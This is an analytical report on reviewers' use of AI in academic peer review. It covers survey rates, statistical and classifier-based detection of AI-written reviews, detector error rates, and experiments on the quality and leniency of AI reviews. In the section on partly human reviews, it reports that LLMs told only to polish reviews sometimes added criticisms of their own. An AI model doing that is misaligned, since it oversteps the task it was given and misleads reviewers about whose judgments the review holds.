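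The most useful comparison is with the medical survey by Ng and colleagues, which ran in the same weeks as the Frontiers survey but found 30% use rather than 53%. Differences in regional mix cannot explain the whole gap. Use in the medical survey ranged from 24% in the Americas to 45% in the Eastern Mediterranean, where only 31 people answered, so no weighting of those regions could produce an average above 45%. Three explanations remain. Medical reviewers may be more cautious, perhaps because manuscripts can contain patients' data. Frontiers asked about "AI tools", which covers more than the "chatbots" in the medical survey. Frontiers may also have attracted more people who like AI. The published results don't show how much each contributed.

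Wording explains IOP Publishing's 32% less well. IOP Publishing asked about "AI tools", as Frontiers did, and asked whether people had "ever" used them, which should have captured even a single use. The mix of respondents may matter more, because IOP Publishing invited authors as well as reviewers, and a PhD student who had never reviewed a paper would have answered no. If a fifth of respondents had never reviewed, the rate among actual reviewers would have been 41%. For that rate to reach 53%, nearly two fifths of respondents would have to have never reviewed. That seems high, though 43% were postdoctoral researchers or more junior, and IOP Publishing did not report how many of them had reviewed.

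In mid-2025, two surveys with published recruitment methods found that about three in ten reviewers had used AI, while the Frontiers survey, which published no recruitment methods, found that 53% had. The lower figures do not refute the Frontiers result, because each comes from a single field and from very few of the people invited, but they make it unsafe to quote 53% as the rate for reviewers everywhere.

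The evidence for 2026 covers only computing. ICML's reviewers build AI systems, so their rate of LLM use where the rules allow it, nine in ten, is probably close to the upper limit for any field. But the gap between that rate and the 22.5% under the ban is wider than any gap in Frontiers' survey, including the one between China and North America. A journal that relaxes its rules could therefore see reported use rise far more than it would from another year of gradual adoption, partly because more reviewers would use AI and partly because those who already did could say so.

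## Measuring AI-written text in the reviews themselves

Surveys depend on what reviewers are willing to say. Where a conference or journal publishes its reviews, researchers can also look for signs of AI in the text, because LLMs use some words and phrasings more often than people do. Some researchers estimate what share of a collection of reviews came from an LLM, without judging any single review. Others run each review through a detector, which is software that estimates whether an LLM wrote a text, and count how many it flags.

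### Estimating a share for a whole collection

The best-known collective estimate comes from *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* by Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024). They studied reviews for four AI conferences: ICLR 2024, NeurIPS 2023, CoRL 2023 (on robot learning) and EMNLP 2023 (on language processing). Certain adjectives suddenly became much more common. A sentence in an ICLR 2024 review was about 10 times as likely as before to contain "commendable", 11 times as likely to contain "intricate" and 35 times as likely to contain "meticulous".

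People use these words too, so finding one in a review doesn't prove that an LLM wrote any of it. But the words' frequency across thousands of sentences can help estimate the share an LLM wrote. Suppose a word appears in 0.1% of sentences written by people and 2% of sentences written by an LLM. If it appears in 0.29% of the sentences in a new batch of reviews, the LLM probably wrote about 10% of those sentences, because 90% of 0.1 plus 10% of 2 is 0.29.

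Liang and colleagues made this calculation with all non-technical adjectives at once. They treated each sentence as a draw from the mixture

(1 − α)*P* + α*Q*

where *P* describes the word patterns of human reviewers, *Q* describes those of an LLM, and α is the unknown share of AI text. They estimated *P* from ICLR reviews for 2018 to 2022, which predate ChatGPT. For *Q*, they gave an LLM papers and the conference's reviewing instructions, and had it write reviews.

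In each set they counted the fraction of sentences that contain each adjective *t*, which gives *p*(*t*) for people and *q*(*t*) for the LLM. To get the probability of a sentence under *P*, they multiplied *p*(*t*) for every adjective in the sentence by 1 − *p*(*t*) for every adjective missing from it. They did the same with *q*(*t*) for *Q*. This treats adjectives as if they occurred independently of one another, which is not true of real prose but keeps the calculation manageable. They then chose the α that maximises the log-likelihood

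*L*(α) = Σ log[(1 − α)*P*(*x*ᵢ) + α*Q*(*x*ᵢ)]

where the sum runs over all the sentences *x*ᵢ in the collection. In other words, they looked for the share of AI text that would make the sentences they actually observed most probable.

To test the method, they mixed pre-ChatGPT reviews with AI reviews in known proportions, from 0% to 25%. The estimates were within 1.8 percentage points of the truth for ICLR and NeurIPS and within 2.4 points for CoRL. Real reviews gave these results:

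| Conference | Estimated AI share of sentences before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 1.6% | 10.6% |
| NeurIPS | 1.9% | 9.1% |
| CoRL | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| EMNLP | no data | 16.9% |

The true share of AI-written text before ChatGPT was presumably about zero, so the middle column shows roughly how much the method overestimates it. Reviews for 15 Nature-branded journals showed no significant rise.

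Liang and colleagues also tested which kinds of AI use their method detects. When they had ChatGPT correct only the typos and grammar of human reviews, the estimate barely changed. When they reduced human reviews to outlines and had an LLM expand them again, the method counted the result as AI text. The method therefore estimates how much of the text an LLM composed, and can't show whether the reviewer formed the opinions in it. Liang and colleagues say they do not believe that many reviewers were having ChatGPT write entire reviews. The estimated share was higher in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline and lower in reviews containing "et al.", a sign that the reviewer had cited other work.

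These are shares of sentences, which can differ greatly from shares of reviews. Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Are we still able to recognize pearls?*, cite a separate finding that at least 15.8% of ICLR 2024 reviews involved AI assistance. That is compatible with 10.6% of sentences if an LLM wrote about two thirds of the text in those reviews.

The estimates only describe reviews from 2023. Newer models may use other adjectives more often, so anyone repeating the study would need new AI reviews to estimate *Q*.

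### Training a classifier on old reviews

Shen and Wang (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, classified reviews one at a time. They collected reviews from 2021, before ChatGPT, at ICLR and the journal Nature Communications. They then told one model, DeepSeek Reasoner, to write synthetic reviews based on papers, in a natural style and 200 to 400 words. For each venue, they trained a detector on equal numbers of real and synthetic reviews, then ran it unchanged on samples of real reviews from later years.

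| Year | ICLR reviews flagged as AI-generated | Nature Communications reviews flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2 of 1,937 (0.10%) | 0 of 348 (0%) |
| 2023 | 0 of 1,887 (0%) | 1 of 287 (0.35%) |
| 2024 | 133 of 1,818 (7.32%) | 8 of 460 (1.74%) |
| 2025 | 392 of 1,961 (19.99%) | 50 of 406 (12.32%) |

Sampling error could shift the 2025 figures by about two points for ICLR and three for Nature Communications, which is far too little to explain the rise.

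Each ICLR year is the year of the meeting, and reviewers write their reports the autumn before. Reviewers for the 2022 and 2023 meetings had therefore finished before ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022. The two reviews flagged in those years are almost certainly mistakes, which is a very low error rate for 3,824 reviews. The 20% therefore describes reviews from late 2024, about half a year before Frontiers ran its survey.

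The Nature Communications result matters more for journals because it is one of the few measurements outside computing. Liang and colleagues found no rise at Nature-branded journals, but their data ended before 2024, as Shen and Wang point out. The steepest increase at Nature Communications came between the third and fourth quarters of 2024.

It is less clear how many AI-written reviews the detectors missed. They correctly classified all the 2021 reviews, 320 from ICLR and 240 from Nature Communications, but Shen and Wang report this as performance on the training set, so the detectors may still miss other AI-written reviews. All the AI examples in that set came from one model and one prompt, while reviewers use ChatGPT, Gemini and other tools in different ways. Shen and Wang think their percentages underestimate AI-assisted reviewing because they expect the detectors to flag mainly reviews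 that people barely edited, but they did not test this on reviews that mix human and AI writing.

### Pangram's count at ICLR 2026

The most quoted measurement comes from Pangram, a company that sells AI detectors. In November 2025, as authors complained online about AI-generated reviews of their ICLR 2026 submissions, the researcher Graham Neubig offered a bounty for an analysis, which Pangram carried out. Emi (2025) reports in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* that 15,899 reviews, or 21%, were fully AI-generated and that more than half involved AI in some way. Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI* (2025) gives the total as 75,800 reviews.

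Pangram used a model called EditLens, which sorts texts into five categories: fully human-written, lightly AI-edited, moderately AI-edited, heavily AI-edited and fully AI-generated. To measure the model's errors, the company ran it on ICLR reviews from 2022. EditLens wrongly classed about 1 in 1,000 of these as lightly edited, 1 in 5,000 as moderately edited, 1 in 10,000 as heavily edited and none as fully AI-generated.

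If those rates still held in 2025, errors on purely human reviews would account for only about 100 of the tens of thousands of reviews in which Pangram found AI use. But the test used only human reviews, so it didn't measure how well Pangram distinguishes heavily edited text from fully AI-generated text, and the 21% figure depends on that distinction.

Pangram also had a commercial interest in the result. When Emi published the analysis, the company was testing EditLens privately with customers and planned to release it a few weeks later. The article ends by urging conferences and publishers to adopt AI detection.

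Independent research supports the company's claims about accuracy. Becker Friedman Institute's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) describes an audit of four detectors, three of them commercial. The researchers suggest that an institution first decide what false positive rate (the share of human texts wrongly marked as AI) it will tolerate, then compare detectors at that limit. According to Chicago Booth, they concluded that only Pangram met strict standards on texts from all four LLMs in the test. They expect performance to change as models and detectors develop, and recommend regular audits.

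ICLR allowed reviewers to use LLMs if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result, so a flagged review did not necessarily break the rules.

Pangram's software has also measured AI-written text in reviews at Organization Science, a management research journal whose editors published the results in April 2026. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) studied five years of the journal's submissions, a sample of 6,957 papers and 10,389 reviews according to WashU's *Analysis reveals AI's impact on research, journals* (2026). *More Versus Better, Part III* reports that over 30% of the reviews show some AI involvement. This figure presumably describes recent reviews, since the sample begins before ChatGPT. It is well below the share at ICLR, as one would expect outside AI research, but still high for a journal.

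### How errors distort a share

A detector can flag reviews that people wrote and miss reviews that an LLM wrote, and the two errors push the total in opposite directions. The flagged share equals the detection rate times the true share of AI-written reviews, plus the false positive rate times the rest. The detection rate is the share of AI-written reviews that the detector catches. Solving for the true share gives

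true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

This is the same reasoning as in the example of the word that LLMs overuse, with "flagged" in place of "contains the word". Suppose that a detector flags 20% of reviews, as Shen and Wang's did for ICLR 2025, and that it has a false positive rate of 0.1% and catches 70% of AI-written reviews. The true share is then 0.199 / 0.699, or about 28%. The 70% is an assumption, and other error rates give quite different answers for the same 20%:

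| Detection rate | False positive rate | True share if the detector flags 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.1% | 20% |
| 98% | 3% | 18% |
| 70% | 0.1% | 28% |
| 45% | 1% | 43% |

When a fifth of reviews are flagged, missed reviews usually distort the total more than false positives do, but false positives matter more when AI use is rare. At Nature Communications, the detector flagged 1.74% of reviews in 2024. If its false positive rate had been 1%, more than half of those flags would have been mistakes. The same rate would explain only a small part of the 12% flagged in 2025, so the increase would remain.

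### How well detectors work on peer reviews

The applicable row of the table depends on the detector and on the LLMs that reviewers use. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?*, built a collection of 788,984 ICLR and NeurIPS reviews, half by people and half by five LLMs, and tested 18 open-source detectors on part of it. They set each detector's threshold to produce a chosen false positive rate on human reviews from before ChatGPT, then counted how many AI-written reviews it caught.

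The best of the 18 was Binoculars, which, like many open-source detectors, scores how predictable a text is to language models. Its detection rate varied widely with the LLM that had written the review:

| LLM that wrote the review | Caught at a target of 0.1% false positives | Caught at a target of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.1% | 45.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 43.5% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 61.5% | 85.5% |

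No other detector in the group caught more than about 19% at the 1% target. Binoculars would therefore have detected much less AI use at a conference whose reviewers preferred GPT-4o than at one whose reviewers preferred Gemini, even if both groups used AI equally often.

Yu and colleagues improved on this by using the manuscript. Their method, Anchor, has an LLM review the same paper, then measures how similar in meaning the suspect review is to the LLM's. It classifies the suspect review as AI-written if the similarity is above a threshold. At the 0.1% target, Anchor caught 63.5% of GPT-4o reviews, nearly four times as many as Binoculars, but it did slightly worse than Binoculars on Gemini reviews.

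In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors on reviews by newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The commercial detectors did far better than the open-source ones. Pangram recognised 98.3% of fully AI-generated reviews and GPTZero 95.8%. The best open-source detector, Fast-DetectGPT, caught nearly all the reviews written by older models but only about 70% of those by the newer ones. On human reviews from 2013 to 2017, Pangram wrongly flagged none and GPTZero 1%. Both companies may have trained their software on these old public reviews, which would make the results look better than they should.

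On these figures, Pangram's count needs little correction for AI-written reviews it missed. Shen and Wang's 20% may need a larger correction, but they did not measure how well their detectors catch reviews by other LLMs. The models reviewers use in late 2026 are also newer than any in these two benchmarks.

### Reviews that are partly human

Many reviews mix human and AI writing, but the calculation so far has treated each one as entirely human or entirely AI-written. To test detectors on such mixtures, Saha and colleagues told LLMs to polish old human reviews for grammar, flow and clarity without changing the content. They discarded any result more than 1.25 times as long as the original. Pangram labelled 3.1% of the polished reviews "AI", and GPTZero 3.4%, although both detectors can also label text "mixed". Pangram's rate ranged from 0.5% to 5.5% depending on which LLM did the polishing.

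Real reviewers may be less careful with their instructions. When the prompts were looser, the LLMs sometimes added their own points to reviews they were only meant to polish. Pangram labelled around 20% of the resulting mixed reviews as "AI". A reviewer could therefore believe that a chatbot had only corrected their English when it had also added criticisms of the paper.

Saha and colleagues also extracted the key points from human reviews and had LLMs expand them, with access to the paper. The key points averaged about 163 words and the expanded reviews 679. Pangram labelled 92.6% of the harder set "AI" and only 5.8% "mixed". The "AI" label fairly describes the text, but the judgments in it came from human reviewers.

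For this reason, Saha and colleagues argue that Pangram's 21% probably overstates fully AI-generated reviewing at ICLR. Polishing alone cannot have inflated it much. Even if all the remaining reviewers had polished their text with an LLM, giving a false positive rate of 3.1%, the formula would lower the 21% only to about 19%. Reviews that an LLM expanded from a reviewer's notes are a bigger problem, because Pangram labels nearly all of them "AI" and its total does not show how many there were. The 21% is therefore a reasonable estimate of how many reviews were mostly written by an LLM, but not of how many reviewers let an LLM judge the paper.

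Other detectors give different results on such reviews. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write reviews from bullet points that summarised human reviews, without showing it the paper. Anchor flagged 5.8% of them at the 0.1% target and 18.6% at the 1% target. It looks for reviews whose content resembles what an LLM would write about the paper, and a review based on a person's points may have different content. If many reviewers use an LLM to expand their own notes, two detectors that both recognise fully AI-generated reviews could still flag very different numbers of reviews for the same conference.

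The share of reviews with *any* sign of AI is even less certain. Pangram classed 74.7% of the polished reviews in the harder set as human, while GPTZero classed 10.5% as human. If Pangram treated ICLR reviews similarly, it would have missed many that an LLM had polished, and "more than half" would be too low.

Newer methods measure how much an LLM changed a text instead of sorting texts into two groups. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not (2026)*, texts with EditLens scores below 0.16 count as human, those above 0.63 as AI-generated and those in between as edited. In that study, text that an LLM wrote was easier to recognise by its style than text that it only edited, but "notably" was still 27 times as common in edited text as in human writing, and "consequently" about 21 times.

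*MixDetect* (2026) goes further and scores each word. It separately measures how much of a text an LLM edited and how heavily it edited those parts, then multiplies the two to get an overall figure. A review would score 0.2 if an LLM lightly edited all of it, at an intensity of 0.2, or if an LLM completely rewrote a fifth of it and left the rest alone. In the second case, though, the review might contain a paragraph of criticism that its reviewer never thought of.

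The organisers of NeurIPS ran Pangram on submitted papers in 2026. They warned that a score of 100% means that Pangram detected AI text in every segment of a paper, not that an LLM wrote all the text.

### Comparing the texts with the survey

| Source | Reviews written | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, four AI conferences | 2023 | Sentences that an LLM wrote or substantially changed | 6.5% to 16.9% |
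| Shen and Wang, ICLR 2025 | Late 2024 | Reviews flagged as AI-generated | 20% |
| Shen and Wang, Nature Communications | 2025 | Reviews flagged as AI-generated | 12% |
| Emi, ICLR 2026 | Autumn 2025 | Reviews flagged as fully AI-generated | 21% |
| Emi, ICLR 2026 | Autumn 2025 | Reviews with any sign of AI | More than half |
| Organization Science | Up to 2026 | Reviews with some AI involvement | Over 30% |

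The recent estimates that 12% to 21% of reviews are AI-generated and Frontiers' figure of 53% can both be right, because the Frontiers figure is the share of surveyed reviewers who reported using AI, not the share of reviews.

Suppose, for illustration, that 53% of reviewers use AI, use it for half their reviews, and have it draft the text in 59% of those. If everyone writes the same number of reviews, 0.53 × 0.5 × 0.59, or about 16%, would be AI-drafted. The 59% is Frontiers' figure for using AI to write reports, which includes polishing, so the real share of drafting is probably lower. If the same people used AI for every review, the result would be 31%, and for one review in four, 8%. The survey is therefore compatible with all the measured shares of AI-generated reviews, but it could not have been used to predict any of them.

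If all reviewers write the same number of reviews, the share who used AI at least once is at least as high as the share of reviews that involved it. Pangram's result therefore implies that more than half of ICLR's reviewers used AI in autumn 2025, unless the heaviest users also wrote far more reviews than others. Such widespread use is plausible among AI researchers, since even under ICML's ban, 22.5% of reviewers told Kim and colleagues that they had used an LLM.

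The measurement at Nature Communications is harder to reconcile with what scientists report. In IOP Publishing's 2025 survey of physical scientists, at most 8% of respondents had *ever* asked a chatbot for a review or used AI to expand a short one. To produce 12% of reviews, such people would have to write more reviews than their colleagues and use AI for nearly all of them.

The two groups differ, and respondents who concealed their AI use or had never reviewed may have made IOP Publishing's percentages too low. Another possible explanation is translation. Twice as many respondents had used AI to translate a review as to expand one. Saha and colleagues found that commercial detectors sometimes label human reviews "AI" after an LLM has translated them. Shen and Wang's detector may do the same, in which case scientists wrote some of the reviews it flagged at Nature Communications entirely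 by themselves in another language, and AI only translated them.

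## How AI changes the quality of reviews

Markram complains in the Frontiers whitepaper that reviewers use AI mostly for surface tasks. This complaint depends on the claim that AI could do more for rigour, which a survey of habits cannot test. Researchers have tested it by comparing reviews that people wrote with and without AI, and by comparing reviews produced by AI alone with human reviews.

### AI feedback on human reviews

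The largest experiment in helping reviewers with AI took place at ICLR 2025, during the review period in October and November 2024. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025, *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*) built a tool that used each new review and the paper to send the reviewer comments flagging vague criticism, questions the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. They designed it to improve points the reviewer had already made, not to suggest new ones.

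They divided the papers at random into three equal groups. The tool covered every review of the papers in one group, half the reviews in another and none in the third. Reviewers saw the tool's comments about an hour after submitting their reviews, knew that an LLM had written them, and could ignore them. The papers' authors and the other reviewers never saw the comments.

Five copies of Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced the comments. Two drafted comments separately, a third merged the drafts, a fourth removed mistakes and nitpicking, and a fifth put the result into a standard format. Automated tests then held back unsuitable comments, such as those that only repeated what the reviewer had written. The process took about a minute and cost about 50 cents per review. Of the 22,467 reviews chosen for feedback, 18,946 received comments, usually three or four. The tool found nothing worth raising in most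 of the others.

Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received comments, compared with 9.4% in the control group. This comparison may slightly overstate the difference, because the 26.6% excludes reviews good enough to need no comments, while the control group includes such reviews. Even if reviewers revised none of the excluded reviews, they would have revised 22% of all the reviews chosen for feedback, more than twice the control group's rate.

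The revisions that Thakkar and colleagues print vary in depth. Of the three described here, only the first clearly made the review more rigorous. In that one, the reviewer had objected that a paper's theorems needed a strong assumption. When the tool asked why that was a problem, the reviewer cited earlier work that goes beyond the assumption and suggested how the authors could do the same. A second reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The tool pointed to a table of results for Llama 2, and the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead. A third had complained that the authors tested only one kind of visual task. The tool offered two sample questions, and the reviewer pasted them into the review word for word.

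Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But Thakkar and colleagues chose these examples from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the tool's suggestions. This shows that reviews improve when reviewers take most of the advice, but nearly three quarters of the reviewers who received comments changed nothing. Across all the reviews chosen for feedback, length increased by an average of 14 words more than in the control group.

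The feedback had little effect on whether papers were accepted. ICLR accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review in the feedback group and 30.8% of papers with none, a difference that could be due to chance. Average scores did not change significantly either. ICLR's *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* describes the aim as better discussion between authors and reviewers, not advocacy for or against a paper. Discussions did get slightly longer, with authors writing 6% more in their replies and reviewers 5.5% more in response. Longer exchanges may mean more engagement, as Thakkar and colleagues believe, but they are also more work for both sides.

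In *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Review*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed and interviewed reviewers who had used an AI feedback tool during live reviewing, and found both opportunities and tensions. Kim and colleagues report that in follow-up interviews, the ICLR reviewers weighed the gain in efficiency against concerns about fairness and accountability.

### Higher scores from reviewers who use AI

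The ICLR tool played no part in scoring papers, but reviewers who use a chatbot on their own may let it influence their verdict. ICLR's public records allow researchers to look for signs of this. In *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) ran all 28,028 reviews from ICLR 2024 through the detector GPTZero. They called a review AI-assisted if GPTZero gave it a less than 50% probability of being purely human, so the label also covers reviews written entirely by an LLM. The estimate that at least 15.8% of that year's reviews involved AI comes from this analysis.

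Russo Latona and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper, because reviewers who use AI might happen to get better papers. Across 3,357 papers with at least one AI-assisted review and at least two human ones, the AI-assisted reviews gave scores 0.14 points higher on average, on a scale from 1 to 10. When an AI-assisted review and a human review of the same paper gave different scores, the AI-assisted one was higher 53.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if AI made no difference.

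To see whether this affected acceptance, they matched each paper that had exactly one AI-assisted review with a paper on a similar subject that had none. The two papers had to have the same number of reviews and the same scores in all but one. For example, a paper with human scores of 5 and 6 and an AI-assisted score of 8 could be paired with one whose human scores were 5, 6 and 7. Papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. The gap was largest, at 4.9 points, where the shared scores averaged between 5 and 6, near the acceptance threshold. About 74% of papers in that band were accepted with only human reviews, and an AI-assisted review raised the rate to about 78%. The published version, *The AI Review Lottery* (Russo, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), also used open-source detectors and reports the same figures.

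This method largely controls for differences between papers, but not between reviewers. If lenient, hurried or inexperienced reviewers are more likely to use AI, their scores would be higher even if AI had no influence on them. There is some sign of this pattern in *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which found that reviews became longer and more standardised after LLMs appeared, particularly among reviewers with little confidence in their own assessment. Russo Latona and colleagues also could not tell whether a flagged reviewer had asked AI for a verdict or only for better English. They did not measure whether the higher scores were wrong, and a slightly more generous review could be fairer.

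Kim and colleagues avoided the problem of differences between reviewers by running a randomised trial at ICML 2026. They randomly assigned reviewers to either a complete ban on LLMs or a rule that allowed limited help with understanding papers and polishing text. All of these reviewers were happy to work under either rule. On the 940 papers with reviews from both groups, average scores differed by only 0.002 points on a six-point scale. Reviewers who could use AI wrote about 200 characters more. The area chairs, who oversee the reviewers of each paper, rated the two sets of reviews as equally good.

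In a larger comparison, Kim and colleagues took the papers whose authors allowed AI and randomly reassigned a tenth of them to reviewers who were banned from using it. The conference accepted 27.0% of the reassigned papers and 26.5% of the rest. Reviews under the looser rule were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them slightly higher, by 0.08 on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Adjusting for length halved the difference in ratings. Longer reviews tend to get better ratings, and an earlier experiment at NeurIPS found that this happens even when the extra text adds nothing useful.

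The trial measured the effect of a rule, not the effect of using AI. Many reviewers under the ban used an LLM anyway, and the looser rule still did not allow reviewers to ask an LLM to judge the paper. Among sampled reviews by the randomly assigned reviewers, Pangram classed 48% as human-written under the ban and 35% under the looser rule. If AI had raised scores by 0.14 points and only 13 more reviewers in every 100 had used it heavily enough for Pangram to detect, the average score would have risen by less than 0.02 points, which is well within the trial's margin of error of about 0.07. The result is good evidence that conferences can permit limited AI help without inflating scores, but the trial could not have detected an effect as small as the one at ICLR 2024.

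### What AI-assisted reviews discuss

Wu and colleagues come closest to testing whether AI makes reviewers focus more on polish and less on rigour. They analysed 188,198 ICLR and NeurIPS reviews from before and after ChatGPT's release, using software that labels each sentence by what it discusses, such as the paper's clarity, originality, soundness or replicability. They identified AI-assisted reviews with Liang and colleagues' word-frequency method. After LLMs appeared, reviews contained more summary and more comments on surface clarity, and less discussion of originality and replicability. These differences were larger between AI-assisted reviews and other reviews than between the earlier and later periods.

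These figures are mostly shares of a review's text, so they can fall even if the reviewer's criticism is unchanged. Suppose a reviewer writes ten sentences, one of them on originality, and has an LLM add ten sentences of summary. The share on originality falls from 10% to 5%, but the reviewer's criticism is still there. Wu and colleagues therefore show that AI-assisted reviews devote more of their space to restating the paper, but not that reviewers thought less about it. Authors who receive such reviews still have more text to read for the same criticism.

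Reviewers are much more positive. Among ICML 2026 reviewers who had used an LLM, 76% told Kim and colleagues that it improved their reviews and only 3% that it made them worse. Also, 76% reported saving time, although 12.5% had spent more. The area chairs in the randomised comparison saw hardly any difference. The two results concern different groups and different uses of AI, but I would give more weight to ratings by someone other than the reviewer, because people often overrate help that makes a task feel easier.

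Among ICML reviewers under the looser rule, 41% had also used an LLM to check a paper's technical correctness, compared with the roughly 19% that Frontiers reported for examining methods, statistics or logic. How much this helps depends on how well the models find faults, which is easier to see when they review papers on their own.

### How AI scores papers

In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) surveyed reviewing policies and had three LLMs review 50 submissions to ICLR 2026 and 31 papers from Nature Communications. They obtained the manuscripts as the human reviewers had seen them. This matters because a published version may no longer have the faults that reviewers complained about.

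All three models scored the ICLR papers far too high. Human reviewers gave an average of 4.3 out of 10, GPT-5 gave 6.8, and the open-weight models Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3 each gave 7.9. GPT-5's average for rejected papers was 6.4, higher than the 5.2 average that humans gave to accepted ones.

Inflated scores can still be useful if they rank papers correctly, because an editor could subtract a few points. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.62 with the average human score, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlations for Llama and Qwen were close to zero, so their scores were almost no guide to which papers humans preferred. GPT-5 also separated accepted papers from rejected ones less sharply, with average scores 0.87 points apart, compared with 1.53 for the human reviewers. That comparison favours the humans, though, because their scores helped to decide which papers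 were accepted.

The same leniency appears outside computing. *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers* compared first recommendations on 300 manuscripts submitted to ophthalmology journals. Human reviewers recommended rejecting 73% of them, while ChatGPT and Gemini each recommended rejecting 2% and revising nearly all the others.

### How many of the human criticisms AI finds

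To compare the content of the reviews, Fichtl and colleagues had GPT-5.5 break each one into separate criticisms. They calculated what share of the human reviewers' criticisms of a paper also appeared in the AI review. As a baseline, they compared each human review with the other human reviews of the same paper.

| Papers | Share of human criticisms in a GPT-5 review | Share in another human's review |
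|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | 52% | 27% |
| Nature Communications | 33% | 14% |

GPT-5 covered about twice as much as a human reviewer, mainly because it wrote more. Its ICLR reviews averaged 3,447 words, compared with 454 for human reviews. Across both venues, its reviews typically contained 36 criticisms, while human reviews contained 11. When Fichtl and colleagues limited every review of a paper to the same number of criticisms, GPT-5 did about as well as a human.

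GPT-5 was better at finding serious problems than trivial ones. It raised 46% of the human criticisms that Fichtl and colleagues' method classed as essential, 34% of those classed as recommended and 12% of the minor ones. It proposed a remedy for every criticism it made. These remedies were more often new experiments or analyses than clarifications, which human reviewers tend to request. An author who received such a review would have three times as many points to answer, and many would require more research.

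Several AI reviews of the same paper cover more than one does. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) used ten AI reviewers for each of 20 computer architecture submissions. With Claude Opus 4.7, the AI reviews included 85% of the comments that human reviewers had made. The same model also checked for matches, which may have inflated this figure.

Overlap with human reviews is an imperfect measure of quality because it gives no credit for a valid criticism that every human reviewer missed. It also rewards an AI for repeating a human reviewer's mistake.

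### Planted errors

Researchers can test an AI reviewer without relying on human reviews by inserting errors into papers and counting how many it finds. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) put 145 errors into 55 ICLR 2026 submissions. Some changed a number in the abstract so that it contradicted the results, some reversed a conclusion, and others misdescribed a figure. Alharbi left the contradicting evidence in each paper so that a careful reader could find the errors.

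The two open-weight models in the study, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review. They found 22.2% when also instructed to check claims against the results, tables and figures. They did best on invalid statistical claims. Neither detected any case where the text reversed the direction of a trend when given the ordinary prompt, such as saying that accuracy fell when the tables showed it rising.

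Giving the models the figures made them find fewer errors and award higher scores. When they received only the text, half of their reviews described figures they had not seen. Across 165 papers, the models' average scores for different groups ranged from 7.0 to 8.1, while the human averages ranged from 3.4 to 6.8. Papers did no better when Alharbi attributed them to prestigious universities, although such bias is a common worry.

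Newer models did much better on a different set of errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), GPT-5.5 caught 71 of 100 planted errors, Claude Opus 4.8 with extended thinking caught 52, and the weakest commercial reviewing tool caught 30. With only 100 errors, differences of a few points mean little, but the gap between 71 and 30 is far too large to be chance. Combining tools caught more errors, because some tools found ones that the best single model had missed.

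Neither study had people look for the same errors, so neither shows whether AI is better or worse than a human reviewer at this task. Human reviewers often miss errors too. In an experiment at a machine-learning conference, cited by Kim and colleagues, only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw. A model that finds half the contradictions in a paper could therefore help a reviewer, but the reviewer shouldn't assume that the rest of the paper is sound.

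### AI against well-paid human reviewers

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) reports the strongest result in favour of AI. The human reviews in the study came from rapidPeer, a service that Harvard University's Institute for Quantitative Social Science developed to give academics feedback on drafts before they submit to a journal. rapidPeer pays reviewers well and asks them to read the whole paper, write at least a page and a half and help the author improve the paper. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high quality. King directs the institute, so he had no obvious reason to choose a method that would make rapidPeer's reviewers look bad.

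The comparison covered 124 papers and 134 human reviews from 2019 to 2026. For each paper, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote one review from the manuscript and the instructions that rapidPeer gives its human reviewers. It wrote another with web access and a prompt designed for AI, making about 12 searches per review.

GPT-5.5 then judged which review of each paper was better. Before it saw the reviews, it listed the topics that mattered for the paper, so that reviews of a paper without figures, for example, would not be compared on figures. It compared the reviews overall and on those topics.

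An AI judge may prefer text that sounds like AI, or reward fluent comments that could apply to any paper. To guard against this, King and Worthington used a judge from a different company than the AI reviewer, rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to see whether the verdicts changed, and checked the claims in each review against the manuscript. They also had former editors of major journals judge a sample of the pairs without knowing which reviews were AI-written.

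The AI reviews did much better than the human reviews on every criterion, and the former editors preferred them too. They contained no fabricated sources, and their rate of incorrect claims was about a third of the human rate. If that rate is per claim, an AI review with three times as many claims as a human review would contain about as many mistakes.

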